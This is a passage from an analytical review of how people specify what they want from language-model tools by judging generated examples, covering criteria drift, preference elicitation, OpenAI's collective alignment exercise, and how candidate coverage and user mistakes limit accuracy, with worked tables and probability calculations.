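4. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the check that agrees best with the grades.

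Let $c$ be the share of bad outputs that a check fails, and $f$ the share of good outputs that it wrongly fails. EvalGen scores the check by

$$A = \frac{2c(1-f)}{c + (1-f)}.$$

(The paper's text describes an average of $c$ and $f$, but its reported scores fit this formula.) A check with a conflict loses points, whereas TiCoder would drop it.

Shankar and colleagues first tested the selection without outside users. Two of them graded every output from two prompts and gave EvalGen 16 of the grades for each prompt. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73 per cent of the bad outputs, while nine checks from an earlier automatic tool caught 49 per cent. Each set also failed 39 per cent of the good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, each tool caught only a third of the bad outputs. Because the researchers supplied EvalGen's criteria, we can learn little from this test about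 users who are still working out their own.

Nine practitioners who had built products on language models then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. In their task, GPT-3.5 listed up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, without using hashtags. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and the other seven started with criteria.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two people began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they required only that most entries be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs repeated hashtags such as "#nike" while others gave only the name. This participant began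 to wonder whether the name alone was acceptable, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Shankar and colleagues call this change in people's standards criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they find out what their criteria are by grading. Grading first helped but didn't prevent the drift, because people kept refining their criteria afterwards and sometimes changed earlier grades.

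Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. Nine people are weak evidence for such a strong claim. Most of them were also working on a task that wasn't their own, and someone who had run such a product for two years might start with firmer views. The researchers doubt that more time would settle the criteria, since people adapted them to the particular outputs they saw and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more assignments. The comparison is plausible, but 40 minutes is too short to test it.

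Sometimes the grades couldn't help because all the candidate checks were based on similar misreadings of the criterion. For tweets containing #Nike, one participant didn't want Nike in the list at all, while another wanted it there without the hash sign. Both got a check that just looked for the hash sign. This suited the second participant, but no number of grades could have given the first a better check.

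### Seven sincere grades and no candidate left

The proper-noun case shows how a change of mind can cause a system that eliminates candidates to fail. Suppose one candidate check, "All", accepts an output if every entry is a proper noun, and another, "Most", accepts it if more than half are. The system uses PICK's voting rules with the thresholds from the regular-expression study, so two downvotes eliminate a check, and a surviving check needs four upvotes to win. Each cell shows upvotes, then downvotes.

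| | Entries in the output | Grade | All | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | London, Nike, coffee | reject | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | Paris, NASA, Adele | accept | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| 3 | Berlin, Sony, traffic | reject | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| 4 | Rome, FIFA, Madonna | accept | 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| 5 | Texas, Intel, weather | accept | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 |
| 6 | Oslo, Lego, Beyoncé | accept | 3 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| 7 | Kenya, Sega, sleep | accept | 3 / 2 | 5 / 2 |

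After the fourth output, the user decides that one ordinary noun among three entries is tolerable. But the third grade has already eliminated "Most", the check the user now wants. The seventh grade then eliminates "All", so no check remains, even though each grade matched the user's standard when they gave it.

EvalGen's formula does no better with these grades, because it gives a higher score to the standard that the user has abandoned. "All" fails both of the outputs the user rejected and two of the five they accepted, so $c = 1$, $f = 0.4$ and the score is 0.75. "Most" fails nothing and scores 0. In the study, EvalGen also required $f$ to be at most 0.2, which would exclude "All" and leave only "Most".

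But both systems discard useful information in the contradiction. Changing the first and third grades to "accept" would give "Most" seven upvotes and no downvotes, while changing the fifth and seventh to "reject" instead would leave "All" with no downvotes. The system only has to show the first and fifth outputs side by side and ask whether the user wants to treat them differently.

The order of the grades is also a clue to whether the user changed their mind. Of the four outputs with one ordinary noun, the user rejected the first two and accepted the last two. Random slips would tend to be more scattered, but they could still produce this pattern, since 2 of the 6 possible orders of two rejections and two acceptances have a single switch. With five rejections and five acceptances, only 2 of the 252 possible orders do, so a single switch would be good evidence that the user had changed their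 mind.

A system that encourages consistency can hide changes in a user's standard. One participant in the EvalGen study twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, because they wanted to match their earlier grades. PICK's on-screen record of earlier judgments might tempt users to do the same.

### Judging cases, answering questions or writing a description

If people's views form while they judge, then a description written beforehand should be a poor guide to their later judgments. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, collected the data to check this. Their 388 participants spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences in one of three areas: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Depending on the group, they did this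 by:

- judging cases that GPT-4 made up
- answering GPT-4's yes-or-no questions
- answering GPT-4's open questions
- writing a description of their own

For articles, two further groups judged real news stories from an existing collection. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted each person's answers from what they had conveyed earlier. Each combination of method and area had 19 to 31 people. Unlike PICK, the system had no formal candidates, and GPT-4 was instructed to come up with the most informative case or question.

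For articles and moral questions, GPT-4 predicted people's answers significantly better with any of the three methods that used its cases or questions than with no input from those people. For email addresses, only having people judge cases led to a significant improvement. Descriptions that people wrote themselves made the email predictions slightly worse than they were with no input, though this may be noise.

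Yes-or-no questions gave better predictions than people's own descriptions in all three areas, although the moral-reasoning groups were too small to establish a significant difference. When the score took speed into account, GPT-4's methods beat written descriptions in seven of ten comparisons. (Three methods in three areas would make nine, and the paper doesn't explain the tenth.) The losses must have come from judging cases or answering open questions, since yes-or-no questions never lost.

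Judging examples worked worst for articles. People who judged stories from the existing collection gave GPT-4 significantly less useful information than people who responded to cases and questions it wrote, and open questions had the clearest advantage. This makes sense because an opinion about one article on fusion cuisine reveals little about someone's interest in politics, while a single question about hobbies can cover many topics.

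The transcripts for email addresses show a similar weakness in judging single cases. One participant rejected `user.name+alias@example.co.uk`, which could have been because of the dot, the plus sign or the ending. Another participant, asked whether to allow subdomains and special characters, settled three points at once by replying that subdomains and underscores were fine but plus signs were not. But the question had to mention special characters first, and judging a strange address brings them to the attention of people who would never have thought of them. Participants also found judging cases and answering yes-or-no questions less mentally demanding than writing a description.

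After seeing the fresh cases, people thought their descriptions covered their preferences less fully. Those who had written about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the moral questions, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One person had written that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

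That person may not have changed their mind. They had probably seen hundreds of .edu addresses and would have accepted one at any time, but didn't think of them while writing the description. In that case the standard stayed the same and the description was wrong. The two participants who loosened the proper-noun rule are different, because they had rejected outputs they would later have accepted.

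### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI has used judgments from many people to revise its Model Spec, a document written in English that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the document changes with use and public feedback. In the exercise reported in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged model responses without having to read the Spec.

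Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about what a model should do. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good response. Three responses represented different realistic opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. A separate model then ranked the same responses by applying the current Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

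OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new wording. In one, a model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the Spec-based rankings closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported those changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read all the explanations from a much larger crowd.

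OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included new guidelines on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the proposals OpenAI didn't adopt were to allow tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. Reviewers weighed risks, such as mass manipulation, that a participant comparing four responses would have had no reason to consider.

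Unlike a regular expression, the Spec leaves room for interpretation, so the ranking of four responses under it depends partly on which model applies it. OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that the new wording matches what participants meant. Participants also judged each case in isolation, with little time to deliberate or weigh one principle against another, so they had little chance to work out any change in their views.

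The people judging the examples also disagreed with each other. In pooled data, two people with firm and opposite views look much like one person who has changed their mind, because in both cases no single rule fits all the judgments. A person who has changed their mind can withdraw the old answers, but asking two people more questions only makes their disagreement clearer. Somebody then has to decide whose view the default should follow, or offer more than one default.

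The choice of responses matters as well. OpenAI says that different prompts, populations and ways of combining answers lead to different criteria and scores in CoVal, a follow-up dataset of criteria from the public. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* recommends making the responses in each set deliberately different. In its tests, using simple prompts to do this greatly improved how well the resulting systems learned differing preferences. If all four responses take the same side, people who hold the opposite view can't show it in their ranking.

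### Intent that people already have and intent that they form

Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, review 198 papers, mostly about systems for writing, coding and design. They sort the systems by what each design assumes about details that the user hasn't specified:

- **Underconstrained:** any reasonable choice will do. Few users care whether an expression contains `[0-9]{2}` or `[0-9][0-9]`.
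- **Underexpressed:** the user has a specific answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it. Someone who types "Regex for dates" may be quite sure that the day comes first.
- **Indeterminate:** the user would accept some answers and reject others, but only works out which on seeing them. The Caribbean is a case of this.

In most designs of all three kinds, the system produces something and the user reacts to it. Ram and colleagues object that designers treat recognition as a universal fallback, even when the user already knows what they want. Someone who knows that the day comes first can say so in a few words, which is quicker than judging four strings.

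This objection is weaker for tools like PICK, because judging also catches the model's mistakes, such as the month-first date expression. The review also can't show how often users have a well-formed intent. Ram and colleagues classified what each design assumes, because a paper about a system doesn't reveal what its users were thinking.

The review's other warning is that when users' intent is indeterminate, the proposals they choose among help determine what they come to want: "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent." If a model offers one list of North American countries without any islands and another that adds only Cuba, the user may decide to include Cuba without ever considering Barbados. Ram and colleagues also cite earlier work on "induced intents", where people come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea.

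They found that systems seldom record which parts of an intent came from the user, and almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm one. A judging tool could easily do both. PICK already has an "unsure" answer, but it removes the example from the count. Someone who leans towards accepting Cuba could instead mark the answer as provisional, and the tool could return to it before using it to eliminate a candidate.

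### Learning or influence

People's judgments may change because they have learned something about the task or about what they want, or because the first examples they saw shaped what they now regard as normal. If they are learning as they judge, a system should rely on their latest answers and ask them to reconsider the old ones. If the early examples steered them, their latest answers are less trustworthy than their earlier ones, and whatever they wrote before seeing any examples is better evidence of what they wanted.

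EvalGen's study contains signs of both learning and influence. The hashtag case looks like learning. Participants discovered a question they hadn't thought of, and two of them answered it in opposite ways after seeing the same kind of output, so the outputs can't have determined the answer. The proper-noun case looks more like influence, because both people relaxed their rule toward what GPT-3.5 produced. That could still be sensible if they continued to think a perfect list was better but had learned that requiring one would mean rejecting too many useful outputs. A grading tool could check for this by asking both whether an output is good and whether it is good enough to use.

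Li and colleagues tested directly whether GPT-4's cases and questions influenced people's judgments. They compared the final judgments of people who had worked through them with those of people who had only written a description, and found no shift. This counts against a strong push in one direction. But they compared the share of each group that said yes to each case, so shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. About 30 people wrote descriptions in each area, so the share of them saying yes to a case also has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, large enough to hide a moderate effect on any one case.

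A better test would vary what people see first. Two randomly chosen groups could grade the same 20 outputs in opposite orders, one starting with the strictest lists and the other with the sloppiest, and then grade a fresh set a week later. The groups should end up with similar standards if people were learning from the outputs, since both saw the same ones, but should still differ if first impressions had shaped their standards. Individuals could disagree in either case, so the comparison has to be between groups. Each group would need about 93 people, ten times as many as used EvalGen, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 70 per cent acceptance on a single output.

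Another test would have one group grade outputs from a weak model and another group grade outputs from a strong one, then have both judge the same new outputs. If only the first group came to accept lists with ordinary nouns, the weak model's outputs would have lowered their standard. The researchers could then show each group what the other had seen and let everyone revise their grades. People who had relaxed their rule for a good reason should keep the relaxed rule even after seeing that a better model can meet the strict one. If they go back to the strict rule, their earlier change reflected GPT-3.5's limits more than what they wanted.

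## What happens when the candidates or the judgments are wrong

A system that works by judging examples can return the wrong specification because the model never offered the right one, or because the user misjudged an example. The two risks multiply. If $c$ is coverage and $s$ is the chance that the right candidate, when present, survives the user's judgments, then

$$P(\text{right specification}) \le c \times s.$$

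Perfect judgments raise $s$ to 1 but don't increase $c$. When the right specification is missing from the candidates, the best a user can do is reject them all, as on PICK's Dates problem, and even that isn't always possible.

### When every candidate accepts 31 April

Suppose a user wants real calendar dates in the form dd-mm-yyyy, and a model generates three candidate patterns. "Loose" accepts any day from 01 to 31 in any month. "Short" accepts the same dates and also allows single digits. "February" is like Loose but allows only 29 days in February. A candidate is eliminated if it conflicts with even one of the user's judgments.

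| Example | Loose | Short | February | User's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-4-2012 | rejects | accepts | rejects | reject |
| 31-02-2012 | accepts | accepts | rejects | reject |
| 31-04-2012 | accepts | accepts | accepts | never asked |

The user answers both questions correctly and ends up with February, which accepts the 31st of April. More distinguishing examples wouldn't have helped. If candidate $i$ accepts the set $L_i$ and the user wants the set $I$, the distinguishing examples and the shared mistakes are

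$$D = \bigcup_i L_i \setminus \bigcap_i L_i, \qquad M = \Bigl(\bigcap_i L_i \setminus I\Bigr) \cup \Bigl(I \setminus \bigcup_i L_i\Bigr).$$

These sets never overlap. $M$ contains the strings that every candidate wrongly accepts or every candidate wrongly rejects, so the candidates never disagree about a string in $M$.

An equivalence query, as defined in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), could return 31-04-2012 as a counterexample, but whoever answered it would already have to know the target.

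### Four remedies

The system could also show strings on which the candidates agree. PICK does a little of this when its last candidate still needs an upvote. But the candidate February accepts 370 combinations of day and month, and only four are not real dates. Ten random draws would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of the four, and a 95 per cent chance would take 276 draws.

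Unlike constructed examples, random ones show how often an error matters in practice. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof that constructed questions can't reduce the number of examples needed to learn a rule that is probably almost right.

**Deliberate mutation.** Prasad and colleagues suggest adding "semantic mutants", wrong candidates based on mistakes people are known to make. Suppose the system adds a pattern that gives every month except February 30 days. It disagrees with the February pattern about the 31st of eleven months, and four of those dates don't exist. If the distinguishing example is drawn from those eleven dates with equal probability, it has a 36 per cent chance of exposing the shared mistake, instead of about 1 per cent.

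The mutant is also wrong, but it only has to be wrong about different examples. The user rejects 31-04-2012, which eliminates the February candidate, and accepts 31-01-2012, which eliminates the mutant. No candidates are left, so the user knows that something is missing. This remedy depends on someone having studied the relevant mistakes, as researchers have for temporal logic, and each mutant gives the user more examples to judge.

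Using several models improves coverage less when they miss the same requests. If two models each miss the right specification for 6 per cent of requests, and their misses are independent, both will miss it for 0.36 per cent of requests, and coverage will be about 99.6 per cent. If the second model misses half of the requests that the first one misses, both will miss it for 3 per cent, and coverage will be 97 per cent.

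Models from one family probably overlap more than that. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied model-written tests in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, keeping only the test suites that accepted a known correct program. The remaining suites by a Qwen model rejected 1.0 per cent of correct programs written by Qwen models, but 6.4 per cent of those written by other families. The suites evidently reflected patterns that Qwen models share. A system that queries several models should therefore use models from different developers.

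When a system shows several outputs, as APEL does, the user can answer "none of these" if they are all wrong. This immediately reveals that the correct candidate is missing, provided the candidates differ on an example that they all get wrong. It can't help with accept-or-reject questions, because whether the user accepts or rejects a distinguishing example, at least one candidate agrees.

Mutation looks like the best of the four for date patterns because it focuses the questions on likely mistakes. When the typical mistakes for a request haven't been well studied, it is easier to use models from different developers.

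### What models leave out

Chen and colleagues' main experiment, published in August 2026, suggests why a model might not list something it would recognise. They showed models 15 English words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". In one condition the model listed every word that fitted, and in the other it judged the words one at a time. Four Qwen2.5 models of increasing size scored between 0.26 and 0.48 for listing and between 0.60 and 0.77 for judging. (The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model omits right words and when it includes wrong ones.)

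The models could express the rule accurately. When Chen and colleagues had three of them write it as a short Python function and ran the function on the words, the score was about 0.98 or higher. Letting a model reason before answering also helped. It raised GPT-5.1's listing score from 0.67 to 0.98, which almost closed the gap with judging.

Neither solution works when no compact rule exists, as with the countries of North America. Each candidate is then more or less a list. If every list omits Barbados, the system never asks about Barbados, and the user sees nothing wrong. Omissions are also hard to find by review. Models reviewing a list detected planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions, and after allowing for false alarms, the researchers couldn't show that the models detected omissions in the word lists at all. A system could reduce the problem by having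 the model judge each country in an atlas and asking the user about the doubtful ones.

The study's lists were of words, not candidate specifications, so they bear on coverage only by analogy. Its results on program tests are closer to what TiCoder does. The Qwen2.5 models wrote test suites for 164 Python functions, and the suites accepted only 19 to 42 per cent of correct programs. For one model examined more closely, 70 per cent of the suites ran properly but rejected the reference solution because the model had got an expected output wrong. After Chen and colleagues replaced the wrong outputs with those of the reference solution, the suites still caught about 95 per cent of faulty programs.

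The model was good at choosing revealing inputs but bad at calculating their outputs. This favours systems in which the model supplies the input and a person decides on the output. In the experiment, however, the corrected outputs came from a correct program, and a person may make mistakes that the program would not.

Wang and colleagues found in their October 2026 study of specifications for C programs that a stronger model barely improved faithfulness. For the 903 faulty programs, GPT-5.5 wrote a valid specification 81 per cent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini 54 per cent. But the researchers' procedure classed a specification as faithful to the requirement for only 26.0 per cent of the programs with GPT-5.5 and 24.6 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini.

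The figure for GPT-5.5 may be too low, because the procedure couldn't classify 303 of its specifications, many of them complex. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning. Still, more of the specifications that let a faulty program pass had copied the program's mistake than had been too weak. This copying is a likely source of shared errors, because five candidates written with the same faulty program in view may all repeat its mistake. If the candidates need to be independent, the system should generate at least some of them from the request alone.

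Some mistakes also go unnoticed because the examples test only part of a specification. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a specification whose postcondition passed every test but whose precondition rejected every required input, so it guarantees nothing about those inputs. They wrote it as a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake. A user who judges only outputs would never find it, so the system should also ask the user which inputs the program has to handle.

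### Eight judgments with a 10 per cent error rate

Now suppose that the right candidate is present and the user sometimes makes a mistake. The right candidate agrees with every correct judgment, so every mistaken acceptance or rejection counts against it. If the user judges eight examples and gets each one wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the right candidate survives a rule that eliminates after one conflict with probability

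$$0.9^8 = 0.43.$$

If elimination takes two conflicts, it also survives a single mistake, which can happen on any of the eight examples:

$$0.9^8 + 8 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^7 = 0.43 + 0.38 = 0.81.$$

With coverage of 94 per cent, as in APEL's simulated test, this falls to 0.94 × 0.81 = 0.76. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates, in per cent.

| Chance of a mistake | One conflict eliminates | Two conflicts eliminate | Two conflicts, 94% coverage |
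|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 | 94 | 89 |
| 10 | 43 | 81 | 76 |
| 20 | 17 | 50 | 47 |
| 28 | 7 | 30 | 28 |

APEL's annotators chose the wrong output 28 per cent of the time, so the last row is plausible for database queries. APEL avoids such a collapse because a judgment that conflicts with a candidate only lowers that candidate's probability.

The increase from 43 to 81 per cent overstates the benefit of the two-conflict rule, because eliminating a wrong candidate also takes two conflicts. A run that takes eight judgments under this rule might take only four if one conflict were enough, and the right candidate would survive those four 66 per cent of the time. The fairer comparison is therefore between 66 per cent with four judgments and 81 per cent with eight.

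The trade is easiest to see with two candidates, one of them right. Each distinguishing example then counts against one or the other.

| Conflicts needed | Right candidate wins (%) | Average number of judgments | With 94% coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 1.0 | 84.6 |
| 2 | 97.2 | 2.2 | 91.4 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 3.3 | 93.2 |

Requiring a second conflict adds almost seven points. Requiring a third adds less than two and can never recover the six points lost to incomplete coverage, so after the second conflict the effort would be better spent on finding more candidates.

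Under any fixed threshold, the risk of eliminating the right candidate grows with the number of judgments. With a 10 per cent error rate, the right candidate survives 16 judgments only 51 per cent of the time, even if it takes two conflicts to eliminate a candidate. Sixteen was the median number of judgments for people who solved one of PICK's temporal-logic problems. A threshold that rises with the number of judgments would help, as would comparing candidates' conflicts instead of counting each candidate's separately.

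Early mistakes can also do more damage than late ones. In *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (2026), learners that updated their result step by step were more sensitive to wrong answers than one that tested every possibility. In PICK, after the right candidate has been eliminated, later examples are chosen to distinguish between wrong candidates.

### Mistakes that repeat

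The calculations above assume that the user's mistakes are independent, as misclicks might be. But a user who thinks every fourth year is a leap year will wrongly accept both 29-02-1900 and 29-02-2100.

Suppose the eight examples test four facts, with two examples for each, and the user is wrong about each fact with probability 0.1. The user still gets 10 per cent of examples wrong on average, but now the mistakes come in pairs. The right candidate survives only if the user is right about all four facts, which happens with probability

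$$0.9^4 = 0.66,$$

whether elimination takes one conflict or two. Four judgments and a one-conflict rule would have given the same result, so the extra four have achieved nothing.

This is a danger for PICK because its two conflicts can easily test the same belief. On VarNames, for example, both conflicts could come from a participant's feeling that names made only of underscores look wrong.

*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) also distinguishes persistent errors, where the same question always gets the same wrong answer, from independent ones. When errors are independent, a system can repeat a question and take the majority answer, which cuts a 10 per cent error rate to 2.8 per cent with three attempts. When errors are persistent, repetition doesn't help, and *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*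 (2018) treats this as a reason never to ask the same question twice. The system instead needs related questions that would expose the false belief, or a second person who doesn't share it. Combining several annotators' answers helped APEL, but it wouldn't correct an error they all shared, such as the same wrong rule for leap years.

### Questions that people can't answer

Some generated examples are too hard for almost anyone to judge. In 1992 Eric Baum and Kevin Lang reported an experiment that for years discouraged researchers from using generated questions. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes it in detail.

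The task was to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as a 4 and a 7. The algorithm started with one image of each and looked for the boundary between them by blending one into the other. In its original form, it would have had a person label each blend in a series. Baum and Lang expected many errors from this, so they let people scan through the blends with a mouse and click on the one that "seemed to lie right at the edge of recognizability".

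The results were poor. Three standard methods that learned from additional ordinary images did better, as did a method that drew the boundary halfway between the two starting images without asking anyone. Only a randomly tilted boundary did worse. Baum and Lang concluded that people could not answer the question. Angluin and colleagues describe people giving very inconsistent answers about a blur between a 5 and a 7, and add that people are generally inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

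Bary argues that the experiment doesn't discredit generated questions in general, because finding the edge between two digits is an unnatural task and the algorithm didn't use further ordinary examples, which the theory allows. This seems right. A date such as 31-04-2012 also lies close to a boundary, but users can tell it is invalid because April has only 30 days. Problems arise when the boundary is vague in the user's own mind, or when the example is so strange that nobody has a view on it.

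Later researchers proposed keeping generated examples close to real ones, for instance by changing a single feature. APEL similarly fills its small databases with values from a real one. Another solution is to let people say they don't know. Angluin and colleagues allow the final rule to classify such cases either way, reasoning that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, the answer doesn't matter. This reasoning works for blurs, but a user who is unsure whether 29-02-2100 exists may still care whether the program accepts it.

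### Approving what the machine proposes

People may also err towards accepting examples because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly. Prasad and colleagues compare this to clicking through security warnings and medical alerts.

Some recent evidence of automation bias comes from PICK's Dates problem, where none of the patterns was right, but 32 of the 50 people who only read the patterns still chose one. Trust in the machine could explain this, but so could tiredness or guessing. Siu and colleagues' participants also leaned towards approval, and Aporia's users didn't always check its tests. None of these studies varied whether people believed a machine had made the proposal, so none isolates automation bias.

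Even a mild bias towards approving or rejecting examples can matter, because it repeatedly causes the same kind of mistake. Suppose a user wrongly approves 20 per cent of bad examples and never rejects a good one. If half of the examples are bad, the user is wrong 10 per cent of the time. But if every wrong candidate is too permissive, as on PICK's RedBlue problem, every example that distinguishes one from the right candidate is bad, so the error rate is 20 per cent. The right candidate then survives eight judgments half the time, compared with 81 per cent of the time at the lower error rate.

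The form of the question probably affects how readily users agree with the system. PICK shows only a string and doesn't recommend an answer, so users have less to agree with. TiCoder shows an input with a proposed output, which encourages them to say yes. A system could measure this tendency by occasionally including an example whose answer the user has already settled.

### Why simulated users do better than people

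In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang had earlier tested query learning with labels from a known target network instead of people, and the method could learn quite complicated functions. A network can label a point near the boundary as easily as any other, so the difficulty appeared only when people had to supply the labels.

Most simulated users in this field never make mistakes, tire, misread the request or change their standard as they judge. A system can therefore score well in simulation by choosing questions only for how well they divide the candidates, even though those may be the questions people find hardest to answer.

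TiCoder's figures show how much this can matter. In its simulation with Codex, the top-ranked program was right 68 per cent of the time after one judgment and 82 per cent after five, against 48 per cent for a random pick. But under TiCoder's one-conflict rule, a single mistake removes every correct program at once. If users make independent mistakes 10 per cent of the time, the figures become roughly

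$$0.9 \times 68 = 61 \text{ per cent}, \qquad 0.9^5 \times 82 = 48 \text{ per cent}.$$

One question still helps, but after five the user does no better than picking at random. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and some problems may need fewer than five questions. But judging by the simulation, asking more questions is probably better only if users make no mistakes, and even a few mistakes make it better to stop early. Researchers could easily add such mistakes, including repeated ones, to their simulated users and report how quickly accuracy falls.

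### Whether better models leave less to ask

Prasad and colleagues argue that better models make PICK more useful, because edge cases and conventions will still need settling. They add that verification normally compares a program with a separate statement of what it should do, but a program generated directly from that statement has nothing separate to be compared with. The user's judgments provide that check, however good the generator is.

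One can reply that a better model will also infer more from context. If a company's existing files all put the month first, a model that has read them needn't ask about the order. And as the model's first answer improves, mistakes by the user become more costly. If the first answer is right with probability $a$, judging can improve on it only if

$$c \times s > a.$$

In APEL's simulated test, the first answer was right 72 per cent of the time and coverage was 94 per cent. If the right candidate survived judging 81 per cent of the time ($s = 0.81$), accuracy could reach at most 76 per cent, a gain of four points. For GPT-5 on the same collection of requests, a randomly chosen candidate was right 71.9 per cent of the time, but coverage was only 76.6 per cent, so the right candidate would have to survive 94 per cent of the time to break even. Eight judgments with a 10 per cent error rate would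 make the result about ten points worse than choosing at random. Choosing between two candidates, and rejecting one only after two conflicts, could still gain up to about two and a half points.

These calculations treat all requests alike, but a good system would vary the number of questions. It could accept the first answer when the candidates agree and ask one or two questions when they don't, starting with a higher probability on the candidate the model ranks first, as APEL does. With better models, it would ask fewer questions, and each would be more likely to concern something only the user can decide.

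Prasad and colleagues are probably right that the need for judgment won't disappear, but the method may not help as often as it does now. Better inference also has a drawback, because a model that is confident in its reading of the context may write every candidate to fit that reading. If the reading is wrong, the candidates share the mistake, and the system has no question to ask. To prevent this, the system could have the model write, for each important assumption, at least one candidate that contradicts it, even when the assumption seems safe.
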